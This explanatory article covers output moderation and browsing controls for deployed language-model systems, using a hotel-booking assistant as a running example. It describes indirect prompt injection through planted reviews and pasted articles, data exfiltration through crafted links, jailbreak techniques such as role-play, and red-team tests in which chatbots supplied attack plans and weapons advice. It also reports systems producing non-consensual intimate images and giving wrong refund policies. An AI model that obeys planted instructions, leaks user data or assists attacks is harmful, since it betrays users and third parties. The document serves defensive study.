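# Output moderation and internet browsing as risk controls for deployed language-model systems

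## What happens between a user's request and the system's answer?

A language model is a program that generates text by using the text so far to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models, and they and many other companies build them into products such as chat assistants, search tools and customer-service agents. Anyone who runs such a product has to decide early on how to moderate its output and whether, and how freely, it may use the internet. Output moderation means checking the output against a policy and blocking, changing or escalating whatever breaks it. These decisions affect each other, because web pages can change what a model produces, and its output can send data to the web.

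A model's developer is the company that trains it, and the deployer is the company that puts it into a product. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation calls its business customers "developers", but they are deployers under these definitions. Users interact with the system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and permissions. Because these additions can differ, two systems that share a model can carry very different risks.

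### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a travel company uses ordinary technology to run an assistant that can open web pages and book rooms. A customer writes that she will be in Lisbon from 12 to 14 March. She asks the assistant to read the reviews of the Hotel Aurora and, if guests find it quiet, to book her a double room for at most 300 euros. The company has her card on file.

Before the model generates anything, the travel company's software assembles its input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: OpenAI, the deployer, the user, the model's own earlier replies, or a tool. The deployer's message holds instructions that the customer probably never sees. In this case, they might limit the assistant to hotels and forbid it to spend more than the amount the customer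 has named. The input also includes descriptions of the available tools, which are added as text, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for deployers. The customer's request follows. Together, these make up the context, which is all the information the model is given to work from.

The labels determine which instructions take priority. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules override the deployer's, the deployer's override the user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranked party delegates some to it. If the customer asked for a fish recipe, the assistant should decline because the deployer has limited it to hotels.

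Some systems now run the customer's message through an input check. This is usually a classifier, a program that gives a text or image a score for belonging to a category such as "instructions for violence". The deployer sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers some action. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says input checks are meant to detect attempts at misuse, and output checks are meant to catch unsafe replies before anyone sees them. If the classifier flagged a harmless message as harmful, such as a request for a quiet double room, that would be a false positive. A false negative is harmful content that the classifier lets through.

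The model then generates its reply one token at a time, each token being a word or a piece of a word. It uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. Some models first generate reasoning that the user sees only in summary or not at all. Checking the reply is awkward because many products display each piece as it arrives, before the reply is complete.

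In the hotel case, the model's first useful output is a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and supplies the details, here "open page" and the address of the review page. The model cannot open the page itself. In the loop that OpenAI describes, the deployer's software receives the call, runs the code and sends the result back to the model with the rest of the conversation. The model then produces a reply or another call, and the loop can repeat as often as the task requires.

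The natural time to check a tool call is before it runs, but this isn't possible with some tools. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a tool that runs on Anthropic's side, where a single response contains the fetch request, the text of the page and the model's reply. By the time a deployer inspects the finished response, the tool has already fetched the page.

The system now adds the text of the review page to the model's context, after the deployer's instructions and the customer's request. A label marks the page as tool output, but it is still text in the same context, and it may be longer than both the instructions and the request. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Strangers wrote most of this page, and reviews are a typical example of untrusted content, meaning text, images or code from someone who has no authority to instruct the model.

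Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat instructions inside untrusted text as information. When a model is choosing a hotel, a review that complains of a nightclub next door should affect its decision, but a review that tells AI assistants to book the penthouse should not. This is a statement of intent, and OpenAI writes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. (The version described here dates from October 2025; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in August 2026, and none of the changes they name concerns untrusted text.) *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser maker Brave, attributes the difficulty to the architecture. Instructions and page text share one context, and no mechanism enforces a reliable boundary between them, so a model may follow instructions planted in a page.

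If the reviews are good, the model generates another tool call, this time to the booking software, with the hotel, dates, room type and card on file. This call spends money, and the deployer can either let it run at once or have the system stop and ask the user first. In a similar example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to book an entire business trip to London through a saved travel account. OpenAI wants the assistant to first set out the dates, the three hotel nights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the reservations, and then wait for the user's approval. Once the hotel booking goes through, its confirmation comes back as another tool message, and the model writes a short reply with a link to the reservation.

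The output check can come at this point, although a check on the booking call has to come earlier to be useful. An automated component called an output filter, usually a classifier, does the checking. OpenAI offers deployers a service that returns the reply along with scores for both the input and the output. The model generates as usual, and the deployer has to look at the scores before showing the text or acting on it. OpenAI advises against treating the scores as an automatic decision to block. If the deployer streams the reply, displaying it piece by piece, the scores arrive only once the output is complete, when the customer may already have read most of it. Streaming moderation instead checks a reply while the model is still generating it.

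### What counts as output

A system's output includes its tool calls as well as the text in the chat window. In the hotel request, tool calls fetched the page and spent the money, so a filter that examined only the closing message would have missed everything that had consequences.

Links can also leak data, because when a person or program opens a web address, everything in it is sent to the server. In an example from the Model Spec, a user asks about a tax credit and mentions her income and social security number. The assistant finds a page that recommends "instant" verification through an address with both figures filled in. Opening that address would give them to whoever runs the site, even if the reply didn't mention it. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

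OpenAI's moderation service covers the details a model fills into a tool call and the results tools return, when these appear in the conversation. It does not cover the tools' names or descriptions. Its thirteen categories are kinds of harmful content, including harassment, self-harm and violence. None covers sending a customer's address to a stranger or booking a room for the wrong night.

### Three degrees of web access

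The most restricted kind of access is search in a stored index. The system searches copies of web pages that a provider collected earlier and does not contact the sites themselves. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a version for organisations with strict rules on data. It can use a page only if a copy is in the index or cache. The copy may be out of date, and pages that require a login may be incomplete or missing. Such a search could give a general impression of the Hotel Aurora but would be a poor way to learn whether a room is free in March. OpenAI also notes that the stored copies can still contain malicious instructions.

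A system that fetches live pages sends a request to the site and gets the page more or less as it stands. This also sends information out, because the site's server receives the address that the system requests. Anthropic tells deployers that website publishers may keep any details the address contains, and warns of data exfiltration where a system handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. Its tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in search results. This stops the model from composing a new address that contains a customer's details, though Anthropic says some risk remains. A tool of this kind retrieves text but cannot press buttons or fill in forms.

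A browser agent operates a web browser by clicking and filling in forms, often while logged in to the user's accounts. To book the Lisbon trip, it would go to the hotel's own site, pick the dates and pay, perhaps with a card the customer once saved there. Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that Brave examined, lets AI agents browse, search and interact with the web on their own. When an agent works inside a user's accounts, the sites it visits may have no way to tell its clicks from the user's, and the agent can do anything there that the user can, including things unrelated to the booking.

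Deployers also combine these approaches. The assistant in the hotel example fetches live pages but books through a separate tool that accepts a hotel, dates, a room type and a means of payment, which allows far fewer actions than a browser would.

The deployer decides whether the system can search the web and whether it uses live or stored content, sometimes by leaving a setting at its default. OpenAI's *Web search* lists live, cached and disabled modes for agents built on OpenAI's models. If a deployer turns search on without choosing a mode, the agent gets live access. If the deployer hasn't included search, a user can't turn it on by asking for it in the prompt. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also offers web search with OpenAI's models, but by default its searches use a snapshot of web content stored inside AWS. Separate settings control whether they can reach the external web.

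### Three sources of harm

Harm can start with an adversarial user who wants a reply that the system's rules forbid. Someone might ask the travel assistant for instructions for making a weapon and, when it refuses, try a jailbreak, which is an input designed to make a system produce forbidden output. BlueDot Impact mentions requests in another language and requests placed inside a play script. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a domain.

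An attack can also come from someone outside the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the system will read, so that it obeys them instead of its user. A "review" of the Hotel Aurora could contain such instructions, and the customer would then be the victim. The instructions can also reach the system without browsing. In another of the Model Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an instruction she may not have noticed, which tells the system to search her email for social security numbers and forward any it finds.

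Harm can also occur without anyone intending it, as when the model books May instead of March or misreads the cancellation terms. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

OpenAI instead groups the deleted files and the malicious web page under "misaligned goals", because in both cases the assistant pursues the wrong objective. That makes sense for a company deciding how a model should behave, but sorting risks by where the harm began is more useful for choosing controls. Restricting which sites a system may open, for example, can help against a hostile reviewer but not a misread calendar.

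An attacker also changes what a test can establish. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in that test that achieved the attacker's goal. Unlike an accidental error such as a misread calendar, an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works, so a rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may not hold against them.

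| Where the harm begins | In the hotel example | Output moderation | Limits on browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants something forbidden | A customer asks for instructions for making a weapon | Addresses it directly: a filter can block the text | Address little of it: the model may know the answer without the web |
| A third party plants content | A review tells the assistant to send the customer's details elsewhere | Addresses part of it: a filter may catch the resulting message or tool call if the policy covers it | Address much of it: fewer hostile pages get in, and fewer actions and less data can get out |
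| The model errs, with no attacker | The assistant books May instead of March | Addresses little of it: a wrong date is not harmful content | Address part of it: the error stays, but with fewer accounts and powers it does less damage |

Limits on browsing can also add to the errors in the last row. An assistant that can read only stored pages may recommend a hotel that closed in January. To catch a booking for the wrong month, a deployer could write a rule that compares the dates in the booking call with those in the customer's message. Such a rule would count as output moderation, though no general-purpose content filter includes it. A confirmation screen that shows the dates before the card is charged is probably simpler.

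## Why check the output of a model that was trained to refuse?

An output check is redundant for some requests that a model has been trained to refuse, but the training sometimes fails, and it doesn't address every kind of bad output. For example, a model trained to refuse bomb-making questions can still give a customer the wrong refund policy.

### Refusal as a matter of probability

In refusal training, which comes late in a model's development, people or another model compare possible replies to the same request. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the preferred replies more probable. After many comparisons, a plain request for bomb-making instructions will almost always produce a refusal. But a request that looks unlike the training examples may get a different response, because the training doesn't install a list of banned subjects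 to check requests against.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explained in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that generative AI can't easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. An attacker may therefore ask the model to play a character, or approach the harmful content in small steps that each look innocent. GAO added that the US standards agency NIST and others had found that no AI system can be fully secure.

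An output check examines the model's reply. A user can disguise a request as fiction or homework, but the reply is only useful to an attacker if it contains workable instructions, and these are often easier to recognise than the intention behind the request. A separate filter also has its own weights, so a role-play that stops the model from refusing won't necessarily stop the filter from flagging the reply.

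### GAO's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO tested the safeguards of four widely used commercial chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October and was released on 18 November 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The companies didn't know about the tests, as FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four chatbots resisted to some extent but supplied usable material within 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

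After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the plans "largely viable", though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions an attack date that matched no scheduled event. The Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), mentions misplaced roads and high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these from ChatGPT's contributions.

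Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline group using ordinary internet search. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much the chatbots added. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The missing baseline is a serious gap for anyone assessing whether chatbots make attacks more likely. It matters less to a deployer deciding whether to rely on refusals, because the chatbots declined some of these requests and the investigators still got the information. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the chatbots with one another.

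The companies all said their products had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, so GAO's results describe older systems. OpenAI reran the prompts behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind them. GAO did not independently verify the companies' claims.

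Three responses in 325 is a little under 1%, but a persistent user may need only a few. Suppose a model complies with 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If an output filter catches nine in ten of the model's failures, the success rate per attempt falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts falls to about 26%.

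These numbers are only an illustration. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from each refusal, and the filter will help less if it tends to miss the same replies that the training missed. Still, the example shows why a second check can be worth having even when the first rarely fails. Anthropic told GAO that it similarly layers its protections because it assumes any single one can be defeated.

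Some safeguards seem to have taken effect late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, although GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* describes the removed text as information the platforms had already given the investigators, so if the removals were moderation, they came after the investigators could have read and copied it.

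### What outside tests can't separate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN ran a different test in November and December 2025. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, according to GMA News's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, on average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in roughly 75% of responses and discouraged the user in 12%. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

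Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, and an average over ten very different products doesn't describe any one of them. The examples are more informative. ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user who was interested in school violence. Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. A filter might flag the rifle advice by itself, but a campus map looks harmless without the earlier messages, so a filter would need the conversation as well as the reply to catch it.

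In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University in Canada tried to measure how much protection a consumer product adds to the underlying model. They ran 420 attacks, each over several turns of conversation, in English and French and across six categories of harm. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, they attacked both the consumer app and the API, the technical interface that deployers use, where the company's own safeguards are thinnest. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so they attacked only its app. Overall, 35% of the attacks produced the full harmful content.

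Gemini's consumer app added essentially no protection, since attacks succeeded 67% of the time there and 62% through the API. With ChatGPT, the success rate fell from 62% through the API to 38% in the app. Steel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the app's safeguards or a change of model explained the drop, because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one.

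Only 5% of attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded, and in this case the researchers could identify the reason, which was a classifier that blocked requests before the model could answer. The classifier checks inputs, so the result supports filtering in general more than it supports output moderation.

The figure for Claude is the best evidence for relying on training. Through the API, attacks on Anthropic's Haiku model succeeded in one of 60 runs (2%). If this reflects training alone, an output filter would have had almost nothing to catch. However, the researchers note that an API can include its own filters. One success in 60 is also statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. GAO's investigators, who had hours to spend on each chatbot, also obtained usable material from Claude, though on a different subject and probably from a different version.

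Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses in CCDH's test, while about half a year later 5% of the McGill attacks on it succeeded. Meta told CNN after the first test that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and the new classifier could be one of them. But the two groups used different prompts, counted success differently and tested different kinds of harm, so the drop doesn't measure the classifier's effect.

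To isolate a filter's effect, someone has to send the same prompts to the same model with the filter on and then off. A company can do this with its own system, and a deployer can do it with any filter it controls. Outside testers usually see only the final reply. A refusal could come from the model's training, the deployer's instructions, an input check or an output filter. If the reply is an attack plan, the whole system has failed, but it may still have an output filter that checked the plan and let it through.

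### Harm with no attacker

AI systems can behave badly even when nobody is attacking them, as Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. GAO gives the example of a system that fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. The user may be asking sincerely, over a long conversation in which no single message resembles the requests the model was trained to refuse. An output check can help if it scores the conversation for signs of risk and adds crisis line details to the reply.

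Many other accidental harms come from replies that look helpful. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Canadian traveller Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

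In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model, and given the date it may not have, but a language model can make the same kind of mistake.

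A content filter would have let the reply through because it was polite and contained no violence, harassment or sexual material. It would let through a booking for the wrong month for the same reason. Catching the error in the reply requires checking it against the airline's policy. A simpler design would answer every refund question with a fixed passage that a person has approved, instead of using the model.

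### Private text and executable text

Models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including personal details. In 2023, researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini spent about 200 dollars on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of memorised text. GAO also warned in a 2025 report, which FedScoop covered in *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI's human, environmental risks*, that poorly secured generative AI could disclose personal information from its training data. Refusal training may not help much, because the request need not mention anyone's private data.

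Output checks work well for card numbers and social security numbers, which have regular formats that a simple program can find and mask. Names and addresses are harder. In the hotel example, a customer's address should appear in her own booking confirmation but not in anyone else's. To enforce this, the filter would need data on who is asking and whose address it is, which a general-purpose classifier doesn't have. Deployers can often prevent more leaks by keeping other customers' records out of the model's context.

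A different problem arises when other software uses the model's output. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes "improper output handling" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The term refers to passing a model's output to other software without checking or cleaning it first.

Suppose the travel company's website displays each reply in a web page. If a reply contains code and the website inserts it unchanged, the customer's browser may run the code as if the company had written it, and the code could then read data from her logged-in session. Or suppose the model writes database queries to look up bookings. If the software runs every query it receives, a badly written one could delete records. An attacker can try to cause either outcome, but the model can also write a destructive query by mistake.

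Most of OWASP's remedies predate language models. It recommends that deployers trust the model's output no more than text typed by an unknown user. The website can convert special characters so that the browser displays code instead of running it, and the database account can be allowed to read bookings but not delete them. These measures don't depend on predicting what the model will write, so they are more dependable than a classifier for this purpose.

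### The deployer's own rules

A developer trains one model for many customers whose needs conflict. A game studio may want graphic battle scenes that a children's tutoring service has to keep out. Neither company can expect the developer to retrain the model for it. Each can put its rules in the deployer's message, which takes little effort and often works, but the model follows those instructions with high probability at best, as it does its refusal training. An output filter gives the tutoring service a separate check by blocking text that breaks its rules. It doesn't help the game studio if the model refuses to write a battle scene, because a filter can't supply the missing text.

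Rules can also depend on who is using the product. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to different accounts, and that the paid, US-based accounts GAO used had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Moderation adjusted in this way can fail if the risk estimate is wrong. GAO's investigators obtained their material through the accounts that SpaceXAI described as lower risk.

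Grok's policy on editing images of people also had to change quickly. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X were posting photographs of real people, mostly women, and asking Grok to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok generated the images and posted them publicly in its replies. X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, then in mid-January announced technical measures to stop it from editing pictures of real people in this way. A company can add or tighten a filter in days, while retraining and testing an image model can take much longer. But the images had already spread by the time X acted. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European programme on children's online safety, cites the case as an example of research that only reacts to events.

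### Legal duties

An amendment to the EU's AI Act entered into force in July 2026. From 2 December 2026, it bans non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the practices it prohibits. A company that offers image generation has reason to check the finished picture, because a request that looks innocent, such as one to edit a holiday photograph, may produce a banned image. No classifier can tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so a cautious company may block all intimate images of people who appear to be real.

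California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. The operator must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't specifically require an output filter, but an operator without one would have to show that training and instructions were enough.

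SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not cover the hotel assistant. The reasoning in Moffatt's case could still apply to it, because that reasoning rested on ordinary negligence law rather than a statute about AI. Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, would set safety duties specifically for consumer chatbots.

Steel and colleagues argue that law is necessary because the market corrects excessive refusals but not most harms. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users to its competitors, while a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody else hears of it. This seems right for many private conversations. Damages of 650 dollars won't change an airline's incentives much, but larger lawsuits might. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded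 child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and assistance, and that OpenAI knew of the planning and did nothing. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account earlier, but said the violations had not met its threshold for contacting the police.

### Which systems need it

The audience matters because a deployer can assume much less about strangers than about its own trained staff. Children are the clearest case for moderation. In the McGill audit, Gemini's consumer app produced usable material about a fictional 14-year-old's overdose in two of six attempts, so a service that attracts teenagers can't treat such output as a remote possibility. The number of people an output can reach also matters. Grok's images, unlike a private reply, appeared on a public network where anyone could copy them. A wrong answer about refunds can reach thousands of people if the system repeats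 it to every customer who asks.

The more severe and less reversible the harm, the earlier the check has to come. If an assistant quotes the wrong fare, the company can apologise and pay the difference, so reviewing a sample of conversations each week may be enough. Nobody can recall an intimate image once others have saved it, or take back bomb-making instructions from someone who has read them. In such cases the check has to finish before the user sees the output, even if this makes the product slower and blocks some harmless replies.

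Protections outside the system also matter. *A Weak First Lock* argues that the importance of the chatbots' failures in GAO's test depends on the defences behind the chatbots, most of which it considers unfinished. Someone with an attack plan still has to obtain materials and avoid detection. A deployer usually can't influence those obstacles, so it can do little more than estimate how far to rely on them.

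A content filter adds very little to some systems, such as an internal tool that assigns each of a company's invoices to one of twelve accounting codes. Only the accounts department uses it, and a clerk reviews the codes before anything enters the books. The software rejects any output other than the twelve codes, so the model can't pass on an insult or a stranger's address. The model can still choose the wrong code, which the clerk might notice but a classifier for harmful content wouldn't.

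## How does an output filter decide, and what follows when it flags something?

To build an output filter, someone first writes a policy describing what it should catch. A tutoring service might forbid instructions for making explosives but allow a lesson on how miners use them. People then split the policy into categories, label example replies, and use these to train a classifier that scores new replies. The deployer sets a threshold and an action for each category. If the filter blocks the wrong replies, the fault may lie in any of these steps, and retraining the classifier won't fix a badly written policy.

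### From a written policy to a score

OpenAI's free moderation service supplies the categories and the classifier, but the deployer chooses the thresholds and actions. Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment, not hate, because chess players aren't a protected group. Self-harm has three categories: content that encourages or depicts it, statements by someone who intends it, and instructions for it. The split is useful because a deployer should offer help to a user who states an intention but block a reply that contains instructions.

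The service returns a true-or-false verdict and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in that category, not a measure of how serious the content is or whether the deployer should object to it. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The classification is correct, but a film archive would have no reason to block the frame.

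Low scores can mislead too. Seven of the thirteen categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a deployer submits an image without text, the service returns zero for all seven even though it hasn't checked the image for them. If the service returns an error instead of scores, the deployer's software should treat the model's reply as unchecked.

The labels used to test a classifier are often open to dispute. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open guard model, an output classifier that anyone can download, and reports a review of 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version. About two thirds were real mistakes by the guard. In 19% of cases the test's label was wrong, and in 18% the test and the guard followed different policies (some cases had two causes). Any published error rate for a filter probably includes some disputed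 cases like these.

Refusals are often hard to classify, because a reply that declines to discuss bomb-making still mentions bombs. OpenAI warns that its service can flag such replies. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that detects refusals separately and can mark any it detects as safe. But a model sometimes declines and then gives the instructions anyway. Lenin and colleagues label such a reply harmful from the point where the instructions begin, which seems the better rule if the classifier can learn it.

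### Why most flags can be wrong

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones. How much the extra false positives matter depends on how rare harmful replies are.

Suppose a system handles a million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore catches 95 harmful exchanges and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Of 1,095 flags, 95 are right, or 8.7%. In general, if π is the harmful share of all exchanges, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

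share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Better detection hardly improves the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful exchanges, that share would be only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%. About 91% of the original filter's flags would be correct on a service where 1% of exchanges were harmful.

Test sets contain far more harmful replies than ordinary traffic does. Across six English test sets, 84% of HaloGuard 2.0's flags were correct, but nearly half of the replies were harmful. It also flagged 14.3% of the harmless replies. At that rate, the system with a million exchanges would produce about 143,000 false flags. The real number should be much lower, since many of the test replies deal with dangerous subjects and most traffic doesn't. To find out, a deployer has to measure the false-positive rate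 on its own traffic. It also has to repeat the measurement, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating.

The same arithmetic applies to a claim OpenAI made on 16 November 2026, when it announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. The Indian Express (2026) reports that in early tests with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, and a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive. The doubling follows from the other two results, since keeping the same number of correct flags while cutting the total to 52% raises the correct share by a factor of 1.92.

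This could still leave most flags wrong. If 95 of 1,095 flags were correct before, 95 of about 569 would be correct now, or 16.7%. If half were correct before, 96% would be correct now. The newspaper doesn't report the starting share or identify the older method that OpenAI used for comparison. Nor does finding the same number of abusive images show how many both methods missed. But the gain for reviewers could be large. In the first example, false flags would fall from 1,000 to about 474, so human reviewers would have about 526 fewer images to look at.

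### Finished replies, sentences and tokens

A filter that runs on the finished reply can check the whole text, but the user sees nothing until then. At 40 tokens a second, a 160-token reply takes four seconds to generate, and a long one can take a minute.

Streaming moderation avoids the wait for a complete reply but adds two kinds of error, as Lenin and colleagues point out. The filter may stop a reply that would have stayed safe, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. A reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe.

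*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a reply one sentence at a time. It holds each sentence in a buffer while the guard checks the reply so far, and it shows the user only sentences that have passed. The model generates the next sentence during the check, which takes about 36 milliseconds, usually less than the model needs for that sentence. In simulations at up to 160 tokens a second, the checks therefore delayed the whole reply by only 36 milliseconds, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model had paused for every check.

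To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the sentence where harm first appears. Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. On WildGuardTest, a common test set, it caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, while a version trained only on full conversations caught 61%.

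On finished replies, SentGuard has the highest average F1 score in Yu and colleagues' comparison, at 88.7. F1, the usual measure of a guard's performance, combines the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct into one number out of 100. SentGuard's lead depends on one of the five test sets, which comes from StreamSafe itself. On the other four, it averages about half a point less than Qwen3Guard, an older open guard.

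Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to predict whether an unfinished reply will become harmful. They took partial replies and had four language models each write four continuations of every one. An existing guard scored the 16 results for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the partial reply. "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high score because most continuations would contain them. An opening whose continuations are usually harmless gets a low score, even if the original reply later turned harmful.

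On a set of 813 harmful replies, StreamGuard intervened by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, intervened late in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's streaming version missed 7.9%. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it intervened on time more often (95.1%), but its false-positive rate on XSTest, a test of harmless replies to questions that only sound dangerous, rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. In 91% of the 813 replies, the first sentence was already harmful, so the timing results show little about how the guard handles replies that become harmful later.

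HaloGuard 2.0 scores a reply after every token. It stops the reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. A single moderate score therefore doesn't stop a reply, but the filter can still stop a harmful reply of only a few words. Lenin and colleagues trained it on 584,575 English replies and marked where the harm begins in each harmful one. Its F1 averages 83.6 across six test sets, compared with 81.9 for StreamGuard.

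That lead is hard to interpret, because Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on those test sets. When they chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, the score fell only to 83.3. But they had also used the guard's mistakes on the same test sets to design new training data, and splitting the data afterwards doesn't remove that advantage.

| Guard | When it checks | What it learns from | False positives on XSTest |
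|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | After each sentence | Full and partial conversations, each with a safety label | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | After each token | Average harm score of 16 possible continuations | 4.5% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | After each token | Replies marked at the point where harm begins | 5.4% |

XSTest has only 368 harmless replies, so the gap between these false-positive rates amounts to three or four replies. Whether a guard checks each sentence or each token probably matters less than whether the deployer holds some text back. Without that delay, even a guard that checks every token lets through whatever the model generated between the start of the harmful text and the flag. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe categories, and SentGuard already works this way.

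Some recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them slow to run after every sentence of a reply. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one of these with a smaller guard that gives only a score. The smaller guard did slightly better on replies (77.3 F1 against 76.6) and was about 150 times faster. Regenerating the reasoning guard's reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. The reasoning guard still had an advantage on users' requests, particularly those with images.

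### Judging the question instead of the answer

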